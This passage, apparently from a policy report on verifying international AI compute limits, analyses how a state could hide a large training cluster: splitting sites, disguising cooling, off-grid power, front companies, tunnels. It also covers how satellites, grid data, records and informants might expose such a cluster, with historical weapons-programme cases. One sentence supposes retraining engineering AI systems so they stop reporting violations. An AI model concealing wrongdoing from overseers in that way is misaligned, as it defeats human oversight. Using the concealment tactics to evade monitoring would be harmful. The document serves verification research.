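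Rahman finds that 34 sites, each with at most 16 H100-equivalents and a connection of 100 megabits a second, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP within two years, at about three times the cost of a single cluster. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,706 such sites with about 75,000 H100s in total, nearly as many as in the example. In one building, the example's cluster could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, so splitting it this finely would waste about 95% of its capacity.

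The model would also be worse than one trained efficiently with 10²⁶ FLOP. Small sites have little memory, so they have to train a small model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the result would be only as good as an efficient run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the amount used to train GPT-4.

A government would not have to accept such tiny sites or such slow connections. Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator, with links ten times as fast, to estimate how many sites it would take to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. Twelve sites with 2,048 chips each would be enough, compared with ten if splitting caused no losses, so about a sixth of the chips would be wasted. With 16 chips at each site, it would take 1,313 sites if memory were unlimited. If each site had only as much memory as 16 H100s, it would take 33,838, and almost all of the chips would be wasted.

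This is why Rahman wants agreements to limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses the same idea, along with a lower limit on cluster size and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic. These measures would mostly constrain private developers who tried to stay within the permitted size. A government that hid sites of 2,000 chips would already be breaking the limit, and it could send the data over its own cables.

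### Smaller sites, but more of them

Splitting a cluster across several sites makes each site look more ordinary. The table shows the example cluster divided into sites of various sizes, using the same 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Its descriptions of cooling equipment at sites of 10,000 chips or fewer are based on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Chips per site | Number of sites | Power per site | Likely cooling equipment |
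|---|---|---|---|
| 84,000 | 1 | 110–125 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers |
| 10,000 | 9 | 13–15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 84 | 1.3–1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 840 | 130–150 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A site with 10,000 chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

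Every site needs electricians, a data connection, security and someone to fix the servers. Parshall estimates that even 130 sites with 16 chips each would need at least one or two full-time technicians, and that electricians and building staff might also notice the unusual equipment. A few technicians can cover sites that are close together, but the combined load on the local grid is then easier to see. Spreading the sites out reduces the load in any one place, but more people then know the secret.

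The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of sites. If each site independently had a 1% chance of being exposed in a year, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 16% for 17 sites, 57% for 84 and almost 100% for 840. The 1% is invented, and smaller sites may be less likely to attract attention. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work much better against private developers than against states, which can threaten their employees and control who leaves the country.

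Smaller sites fit in more places, but a cluster needs more of them. Parshall estimates that fewer than 1,000 American sites use enough power to mask 2,048 chips, while about 235,000 could mask 16. The example's cluster would occupy 41 of the larger hosts or 5,250 of the smaller ones. If inspectors could enter any possible host and always recognised hidden servers, about 70 random visits would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 41. The same chance of finding one of the 5,250 would take about 130 visits, less than twice as many, even though each site would be 128 times smaller.

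Those numbers are for the United States, and they depend on inspectors knowing about every possible host and being able to get in. Inspectors would not have a military tunnel on their list of hosts. If they found one site, its records and staff might lead them to others, but they would have to move quickly. According to Rahman, training with the newest methods can continue after a site is lost, so the remaining chips could keep working during the investigation.

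## Searching for undeclared sites by satellite, power use and purchases

Outsiders have to look for an undeclared data centre through the traces it leaves. The table compares the main ways of doing this. The sizes given are for sites that nobody has tried to disguise.

| Method | What it measures | Smallest site it can find | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, generators, substations | About 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents | Cloud, existing buildings, indoor or underground equipment |
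| Thermal infrared | Heat from roofs, cooling units and transformers | No published threshold | Cloud, hot neighbours, heat released elsewhere |
| Radar | The shape of buildings and of the ground | No published threshold | Existing buildings, deep tunnels |
| Grid data | Large, steady use of electricity | About 10 megawatts, but many other users look alike | Off-grid power, a host that already uses a lot, closed records |
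| Tenders, permits and suppliers | Purchases, loans, building work | A single rack, if a document names it | Secret budgets, front companies, closed databases |

### Photographs from orbit

A satellite image shows only the outside of a building, so analysts look for equipment that data centres need and warehouses don't. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

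The detail an analyst can see in a satellite image depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-metre pixels, which can show cleared land and new roofs. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, identifying the equipment takes pixels of 50 centimetres or less. The small fans on some cooling units are clear only below 30 centimetres.

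Commercial satellite images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost $144 million. A government with its own satellites would avoid that cost, but it would still have to examine the images.

Photographs are most useful while a site is under construction. FAS followed a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structure was complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem close to complete until August. Once a data centre is finished, its exterior barely changes. FAS therefore considers optical images poorly suited to monitoring a working data centre or finding one whose location is unknown.

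Construction can be quick in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100-megawatt facility, nearly enough for the example's cluster, in under 12 months. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on the industry. They also report high vacancy rates, so the government could fill an empty data centre that already has power and cooling, and satellite images would show no construction.

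The government could also choose a less conspicuous design. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as servers use more power in the same space. A secret training run could also do without backup generators, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume after a power cut.

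### How Epoch AI sized Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful test of what photographs can reveal, because it is almost exactly as large as the hidden cluster in the example. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's computing power for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

They began with the cooling equipment. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings that appeared complete. Epoch AI has a model that uses the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Its estimate for the four buildings together was 286 megawatts.

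Cottier and Bye then checked which buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts". A satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown signs of operation.

Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217 because the racks were reportedly only about 76% full. The three working buildings account for 170 of those 217 megawatts.

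The chips can't be identified from photographs, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips are in use four months after they are sold. They estimated that there were 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

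The power estimate is probably the more reliable part. Epoch AI tested its cooling model on a Google building in Nebraska with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But an analyst has to identify the cooling equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

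After searching China's main data-centre hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If the example's 84,000 H100-equivalents were all at one unconcealed site, it would therefore be one of the four or so largest AI data centres in the country. Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing a site that size. Horinger took about 20 months to go from cleared land to its first working building, which gave satellites plenty of time to photograph it.

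However, Horinger was built openly. Construction began after an official ceremony, Huawei's own documents described the servers, and the local government announced that the fourth building had completed a filing. Analysts would have none of this information for a secret site, and its chips might be missing from the sales figures too. The wide interval also limits how well photographs could check declared sites. If Huawei declared 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger but had 100,000, the images would be consistent with either number.

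### Heat and radar

A thermal infrared sensor measures the radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it can help show whether a finished building is in use. The thermal pixels of America's Landsat satellites are 100 metres wide. A site with 10,000 chips could have a roof of about 2,000 square metres, a fifth of the area of one pixel. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has 3.5-metre pixels, so the same roof would cover about 160 of them.

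SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, showing some cooling units and transformers clearly working and others not. A similar image could expose activity in a Chinese data centre that was supposed to be empty. But the Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and because mining machines turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do, an analyst could not tell from the image which kind of machine was inside.

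Scher and Thiergart suggest looking at temperatures over a whole day. A data centre may stay within a narrow range because its chips and cooling run constantly, whereas an office cools at night. But an aluminium smelter also runs day and night, so this clue would be least useful on the industrial sites where a cluster might be easiest to hide.

Thermal images work better for checking a known place than for searching a country. In an exercise described by Stanford HAI, a university institute, analysts used them to confirm that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again, but they already knew where the reactor was. Each image from SatVu, a company that sells them, covers 16 square kilometres, according to its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so covering China once would take 600,000 images. Thick cloud also blocks thermal infrared, although SatVu advertises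 monitoring "regardless of weather".

A radar satellite sends out microwaves and builds an image from the echoes, so it works through cloud and at night. This would help in Guizhou, a cloudy southern province with many large data centres. Radar can show new buildings and earthworks. By comparing two passes, analysts can also detect the ground sinking by a centimetre or less, which may happen above a shallow tunnel. A tunnel deep in solid rock may cause no measurable movement. Radar doesn't measure heat, so it can't distinguish a working data centre from an empty one. FAS lists radar only as a subject for future research on data centres, and nobody has published the minimum size of data centre it could detect.

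For an underground site, the digging may be the best clue. Excavating a hall big enough for the example's cluster would produce 85,000 cubic metres of rock, enough to cover 17,000 square metres if piled five metres high. Workers could take it to a mine or a dam, where another heap of rock would look normal. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have several ways to detect underground construction. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that someone has to place them nearby, so they can only confirm an existing suspicion. Damping the machinery might also make the vibrations too weak to detect.

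### Electricity records

The example's cluster would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year if it drew 125 megawatts continuously. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the cluster would account for about 0.01% of the total. National statistics therefore would not reveal it, and a verifier would need to examine power use by individual customers or in local parts of the grid.

Verifiers would look for a large load that hardly changes between day and night. A utility company would easily see a customer drawing 10 megawatts, but many customers have a similar pattern, including paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospitals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. A verifier who saw a flat load of that size would know that something was running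 all the time, but not what it was.

In China, the state owns the main grid companies. Wasil and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that foreign governments could get grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with their own devices. They acknowledge that catching smaller violations may take more precise methods. Permission to install meters would make the work much easier, but inspectors would still need to know which lines to measure.

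Photographs can replace some of the missing records. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, the local utility published the capacity of one substation, 150 megawatts. FAS saw that another substation on the site was about the same size and inferred that it had the same capacity, which matched the utility's later announcement. Analysts could make similar comparisons in China, except where the equipment is indoors.

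A government could evade grid analysis by generating its own electricity or by putting the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten still think grid data complements satellites well, because a building that looks ordinary from above may use far more electricity than expected.

### Tenders, permits and suppliers

Records can reveal amounts of hardware too small for any satellite to detect, such as the rack of 72 restricted chips in Shanghai that loan documents exposed. In principle, outsiders could also discover a data centre before construction starts, from a land purchase or a request for a grid connection.

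A data centre needs more than AI chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of other specialised components for their records. The cluster in the example might need about 50 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each for full backup, as well as transformers, chillers and thousands of optical parts. Foreign suppliers might cooperate, but Chinese ones would probably follow their government's orders. A government could also hide the extra generators in much larger orders by buying through companies that build ordinary data centres.

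Permits are very useful in the United States, where local governments put many of them online. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may give the number and capacity of the generators, the site's address and a plan of the buildings. China's local governments also publish some documents, such as the notice about Horinger's fourth building, but they would not do so for a secret military project.

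Researchers can still learn a lot about commercial data centres in China from records. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified more than 250 AI data centres, and Strider's promotional material for the report counts 856 organisations behind the country's AI development. Everlyn and colleagues point out that the records have gaps even without deliberate secrecy, because ByteDance, the largest tenant, publishes no American-style annual report and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

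Some Chinese records have become harder to reach from abroad. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, closed parts of its collection, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks, to foreign subscribers. In the same period the financial-data company Wind stopped giving many overseas customers company registry details, which help show who really owns a front company. Procurement notices appear to have remained at least partly open, as C4ADS was still finding restricted Nvidia chips in contracts from January 2026. But each published discovery gives officials another reason to remove such notices.

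Combining the remaining records could reveal more than checking each one separately. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes a system modelled on anti-money-laundering checks that would link companies, equipment orders, shipments, building permits, power use and job advertisements. An unknown company that leased a warehouse, ordered chillers and hired network engineers would stand out, even if each record looked innocent by itself. The post calls the idea very raw and says that an AI model suggested the sources. Most of the government databases it names are American, so a system for China would have much less data to start with.

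### What open research finds when nobody is hiding

Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI's catalogue covered sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. That percentage was already old, since it was Epoch AI's figure for November 2025, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

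The other 54% includes many sites that nobody at Epoch AI has looked for yet, so their absence from its data doesn't show that they are invisible. Epoch AI is a small research group that works mainly with commercial images and public documents. It studies the largest sites first, most of its entries are in the United States, and it generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. The share it covers has tripled in about a year, probably because the group has studied more sites and because several enormous ones have opened.

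Unlike Epoch AI, an intelligence service can point its own satellites at the same place every day, intercept communications and recruit people who work there. It may also have been watching China's military sites for decades. The public can't tell how much it has found, because publishing its discoveries would help China hide its sites better.

But the 46% could also make finding a secret site look easier than it is. Epoch AI turns to satellite images only after getting leads, mostly from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. A secret site would generate few of those leads. Epoch AI also warns that it misses obscure data centres, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. The example's cluster would draw roughly 100 megawatts, close to the size below which the catalogue becomes patchy.

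### Smaller sites and more look-alikes

A smaller hidden cluster is harder to find, because its site looks more ordinary and many more buildings resemble it. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement has to lower the amount of computing power it permits, finding hidden sites would be the first part of it to fail. Tracking new chips doesn't have this problem, because inspectors can record each chip at the factory however few chips a dangerous cluster needs.

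Cooling equipment does little to narrow the search, especially for smaller sites. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have central chillers, but so do about 3% of America's roughly six million commercial buildings, which leaves 180,000 candidates. A site with 100 would need only ordinary air-conditioning units, which some 43% of the buildings, or about 2.5 million, have. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and produce fewer documents, so records are less helpful in finding them.

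Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts when nobody disguises them. But they can't rule out that a government using disguise could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the example's 84,000. They think a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal, but say there is little research on what a determined government could do.

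A search would now have to cover many more data centres than when researchers first estimated the number of candidates. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated with 70% confidence that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts. That range was probably too low even then, partly because many Chinese sites were missing. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives a 2023 figure of 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres for China alone, a category that officially starts at about 7.5 megawatts.

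No newer count uses the same threshold. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 facilities in China with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. They average about 24 megawatts each, so several hundred must be above 10 megawatts. A commercial database described by Bordelon, a Princeton librarian, lists more than 13,000 data centres of all sizes worldwide. None of these counts include factories or military bases, which could also house a hidden cluster.

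### What software adds

Software could examine far more images than human analysts can. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. In its test, the program detected every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to set the threshold precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on this single analysis.

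Recognising data centres in a set of test images is also easier than finding one in a whole country. FAS considers automated detection "primarily conceptual" for now, because it would need many example images and data centres are hard to tell from other industrial buildings. Researchers at ORNL, an American government laboratory, say that satellites collect plenty of images, but people have to label the objects in them before a program can learn, and something like a car may fill only one or two pixels.

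A program can also use records to identify data centres that were probably built for AI, as one did in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). It was trained on facilities with public evidence of AI use and treated the others as unknown, since a lack of evidence doesn't show that a site has no AI chips. The program could pick out groups of facilities in which AI use was more common than average, but it couldn't determine for certain what any one facility was for.

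Software would be most useful to a verifier for choosing which sites analysts should check first. It could compare new satellite images of China with old ones every week, and rank thousands of changed or unusual sites by how suspicious they looked. The ranking would be less reliable for hidden sites, because a program trained on openly built data centres may not recognise one designed to look different.

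### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a verifier has a list of 2,000 candidate buildings, and one of them contains the hidden cluster. A test of satellite images catches a real cluster 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of innocent buildings. All of these numbers are invented, but the list is a plausible length for China's data centres and larger industrial sites. The expected number of innocent buildings that the test flags is:

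1,999 × 0.05 ≈ 100

The chance that any one flagged building is the cluster is then:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

So a test that sounds very accurate would be wrong about more than 99% of the buildings it flagged, because innocent buildings far outnumber hidden clusters.

Suppose the verifier applies another test, perhaps of electricity use, to the flagged buildings. If this test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, only about five of the 100 wrongly flagged buildings remain. The chance that a building flagged by both tests is the cluster rises to about 14%. The table extends the calculation to three tests and shows how much harder the search becomes with 20,000 candidates.

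| Tests that flag the building | Chance that the cluster is still on the list | Innocent buildings left out of 2,000 | Chance that a flagged building is the cluster | Innocent buildings left out of 20,000 | Chance that a flagged building is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 0.9% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 81% | 5 | 14% | 50 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.25 | 74% | 2.5 | 23% |

Each added test also gives the verifier another chance to miss the cluster. After three tests, the verifier would have wrongly cleared it 27% of the time. A verifier could avoid some of these misses by keeping as suspects any buildings flagged by at least two of the three tests, but this would cause more false alarms.

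Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A bitcoin mine has large cooling units, gives off heat and uses a steady supply of electricity, so all three tests could wrongly flag it for the same reason. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the 100 innocent buildings instead of 5%, about 50 would remain under suspicion, and the chance that any one of the remaining buildings was the cluster would rise only from 0.9% to 1.6%. The verifier would do better to follow satellite images with a different kind of evidence, such as purchase records. Teague and colleagues recommend a similar combination for underwater sites, where satellites and supply-chain checks would each make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

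The calculation also assumes that the cluster is in one of the flagged buildings. If it is in a tunnel that no analyst has noticed, further tests will only rule out the buildings on the list.

With five or six buildings left, the obvious next step is to inspect them. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Without a right to enter, foreign analysts would have to keep watching all of the remaining buildings from outside, even though most of them probably weren't secret data centres.

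## How past secret weapons programmes came to light

Intelligence services have often had to decide which of many suspicious buildings matter. Six well-documented weapons programmes show how long a state can keep such a building secret and what reveals it. In the table, a programme counts as exposed once outsiders could identify it with some confidence, often years after they first suspected something.

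| Programme | Work began | Exposed | Years | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: uranium enrichment with magnets | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | A defector, then inspectors' photographs |
| Soviet Union: biological weapons | About 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
| Syria: nuclear reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Iran: enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exiled opposition group |
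| Iran: enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Several intelligence sources together |
| China: missile silos near Yumen | 2020 | 2021 | 1 | Commercial satellite images |

### Iraq's enrichment plant

A uranium bomb requires enriched uranium, which has a raised share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In 1982 Iraq began work on enriching uranium by separating its isotopes with strong magnets, a method from the American bomb project of the Second World War. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) describes how intelligence agencies, independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, all overlooked the possibility that anyone would use this method. Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, estimated that the whole nuclear programme employed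 about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

Iraq developed the equipment at Tuwaitha. IAEA inspectors were already visiting the site, but they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. For production, Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Its main building had transformers for about 132 megawatts, slightly more than the 110 to 125 megawatts that the example's hidden cluster of 84,000 H100-equivalents would need. An underground line supplied the power. The building had no air defences or rows of fences, because the surrounding area was closed to civilians.

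During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. They realised it was important only after an American aircraft, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building with a few rockets and hundreds of people rushed to remove the equipment. Only eight of the planned 70 separators were running by then, so the plant would have given off much less heat than a working AI cluster. Even so, analysts did not work out what the building was for from the size of its power supply.

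Suppliers didn't expose the plant either. A Yugoslav firm constructed the buildings, and European foundries cast the huge iron magnet cores in a rough form that didn't look suspicious.

After its defeat, Iraq had to declare its weapons programmes. In its first declaration, in April 1991, it denied having any forbidden nuclear material, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Then an electrical engineer fled the country and described the magnet project. In June, while guards kept inspectors waiting at the gate of a military compound, the inspectors photographed about 100 trucks carrying equipment out of the back. A Pentagon official quoted in *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* said that at least three knowledgeable Iraqi officials had defected since the war. One of them told inspectors which building and room in Baghdad held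 the nuclear documents.

All of this happened after Iraq had lost a war and agreed to let inspectors in. Without the war, the programme would probably have stayed secret for longer than nine years.

### Syria, Iran and the Soviet Union

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American officials identified the reactor. By 2003 they believed that North Korea was helping Syria with something nuclear, but they didn't know what or where. In 2005 they received indications of a project in the eastern region of Dayr az Zawr. They then searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates.

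Syria hid the shape of a nuclear reactor it was building by adding thin outer walls and a false roof, and ran the cooling water to an underground tank. US officials became certain that the building was a reactor only in spring 2007, when they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building, and matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images. The officials didn't explain where the photographs came from, but later press accounts say that Israeli agents copied them from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, before the reactor had started operating.

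Syria's reactor was similar in size to one in North Korea that produces about 25 megawatts of heat, a fifth of what the cluster in the example would release. But Syria had not yet switched it on, so a heat sensor would not have detected it. A heat sensor would also miss a hidden data centre until its chips started running.

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named Iran's Natanz plant at a press conference in Washington. It is disputed whether the group's information came from its own contacts or from a foreign intelligence service, and American officials have suggested that they already knew about the site. Iran's second plant, Fordow, was in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. Western governments watched the tunnels for several years and combined several kinds of intelligence before they announced in September 2009 that Iran was building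 an enrichment plant there. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that those governments knew.

The Soviet biological weapons programme may be the closest parallel to secret AI work, because its laboratories looked like civilian ones and did much of the same research. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its programme through Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical agency. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

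### China's missile silos

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, of the Middlebury Institute in California, announced that commercial satellite images showed about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in north-west China. Within two months, other American researchers, also working without informants, had found two more silo fields, bringing the total to about 300 silos.

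This was impressive open research, but it doesn't show that outsiders would find a hidden data centre. A silo field is a grid of holes about three kilometres apart in open desert. Builders had covered the holes with inflatable domes, which hid the work inside but made the grid easier to recognise. China may not have minded the discovery, since missiles deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them. A secret computing cluster could go into an existing building, and its owner would gain little if others knew about it.

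North Korea built a uranium enrichment plant inside an existing building at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site. Foreign satellites had been photographing the site for decades, but the public learned about the plant from North Korea, which showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges in November 2010. The building had held other equipment when Hecker visited it in 2008.

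### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

Satellites can also lead to false alarms. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a reactor or a plutonium plant underground at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. Thousands of people were digging there. The suspicion appeared in the press in August and threatened to end a 1994 agreement under which North Korea had frozen its known plutonium programme.

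North Korea allowed inspectors to visit the site in May 1999, after months of negotiation and with more American food aid on the way. They found a large, unfinished and empty set of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site held no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout was poorly suited to either. Inspectors returned a year later and found it still empty.

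The images correctly showed a big underground project, but they could not show what it was for. The military complex in south-west Beijing raises the same difficulty, though in this case nobody has negotiated a visit.

### Informants and satellites

Defectors, exiles or copied photographs provided the decisive evidence in four of the six cases in the table. Satellite images did so in one, and a mixture of evidence did so for Fordow. Six famous cases are too few to give a reliable percentage, and official accounts may leave out intercepted messages and other secret methods. But human sources seem to have been especially important for showing what a building was for, which is also the hardest thing to learn about a data centre from orbit.

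Human sources and satellites worked best together. In Syria, a tip narrowed the search to one region, images found the building, and the stolen photographs identified it. The earlier calculation of false alarms shows why the first step matters. With 2,000 candidate buildings, a building flagged by the imaginary satellite test had a 0.9% chance of being the hidden cluster. If an informant could reduce the list to 20 buildings, the same test would do far better:

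0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

Informants can also be wrong, or lie. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The American government used his story in its case for war, and he later admitted that he had made it up. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, warns that AI makes such fabrication easier, because a chatbot can supply a false informant with plausible names, documents and technical detail. A verifier would want a second source. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet scientists received the American plutonium bomb design from two spies, and the agreement between the spies' reports helped to rule out a trick.

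The record is also biased, because it leaves out programmes that nobody ever found. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and only then told the world, in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme but had not exposed the bombs. If South Africa had kept quiet, the episode might still be a rumour. Current programmes that are still secret are missing too. One that began in 2020 and stayed secret as long as the Soviet one would not come to light until 2036. So the table can show how exposure happens, but not how likely it is, and its average of about six years is probably too short for secret programmes in general.

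### How many people would have to know

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. It may also need fewer people.

Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, and their lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. A secret project could manage with fewer researchers, especially if it started from an existing Chinese model. The table gives rough guesses for the example's cluster in a single new building.

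| Group | People involved | People who would know the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 100–500 | 100–500 |
| Builders and equipment installers | 500–2,000 | 10–50 |
| Technicians and guards | 50–200 | 20–100 |
| Grid company staff | 20–50 | 0–10 |
| Staff at chip makers, cloud companies and shippers | 100–500 | 10–50 |
| Officials and security services | 50–200 | 50–200 |
| Total | About 800–3,500 | About 200–900 |

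Even the top of this range is about an eighth of the 27,000 people who worked on Iraq's programme. China would not need most of the builders if it used an empty data centre. Splitting the cluster among many sites would involve more technicians, guards and local officials.

Whether someone talks depends on the number of insiders and on how likely each one is to do so. Suppose there are 500 insiders, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the project to a foreign government in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

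1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Over five years it would be 92%. If the chance per person were 1 in 10,000, the figures would fall to 5% over one year and 22% over five years.

Iraq's record suggests that the lower rate is possible. None of its 7,000 scientists is known to have told a foreign government about the magnet project before the war. If an average of 3,500 were at work during the nine years, they put in about 31,500 person-years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, there would have been only a 4% chance that none of them told, so the true rate was probably lower still. However, many of the scientists may have known only their own part of the work, and Iraqis had unusually good reason to fear their government. The calculation also treats each person's decision as independent, although one arrest could frighten hundreds into silence.

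Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that they passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. Most of them acted out of political belief. Ted Hall, a physicist, was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. Security officers could not reject scientists for their politics, because the project needed the best scientists available. A secret Chinese AI project might also have to choose between talent and loyalty.

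Automation would reduce the risk of leaks. Baker and colleagues expect people to remain as leaders, builders and maintenance staff even if AI systems do all the engineering, but those groups are easier to vet or to keep ignorant. They also suggest requiring the AI systems that do the engineering to report violations. A state could retrain those systems not to report, but the people who did the retraining would then know about the deception.

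### Would missing researchers show?

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A verifier might hope to spot a secret AI project in the same way.

The hope is strongest if only a few researchers matter. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, guessed that the top 500 account for most of the progress in algorithms, but the same post gives figures of about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and 70,000 people at the leading conferences. Scher's overall estimate of the relevant population is in the tens of thousands.

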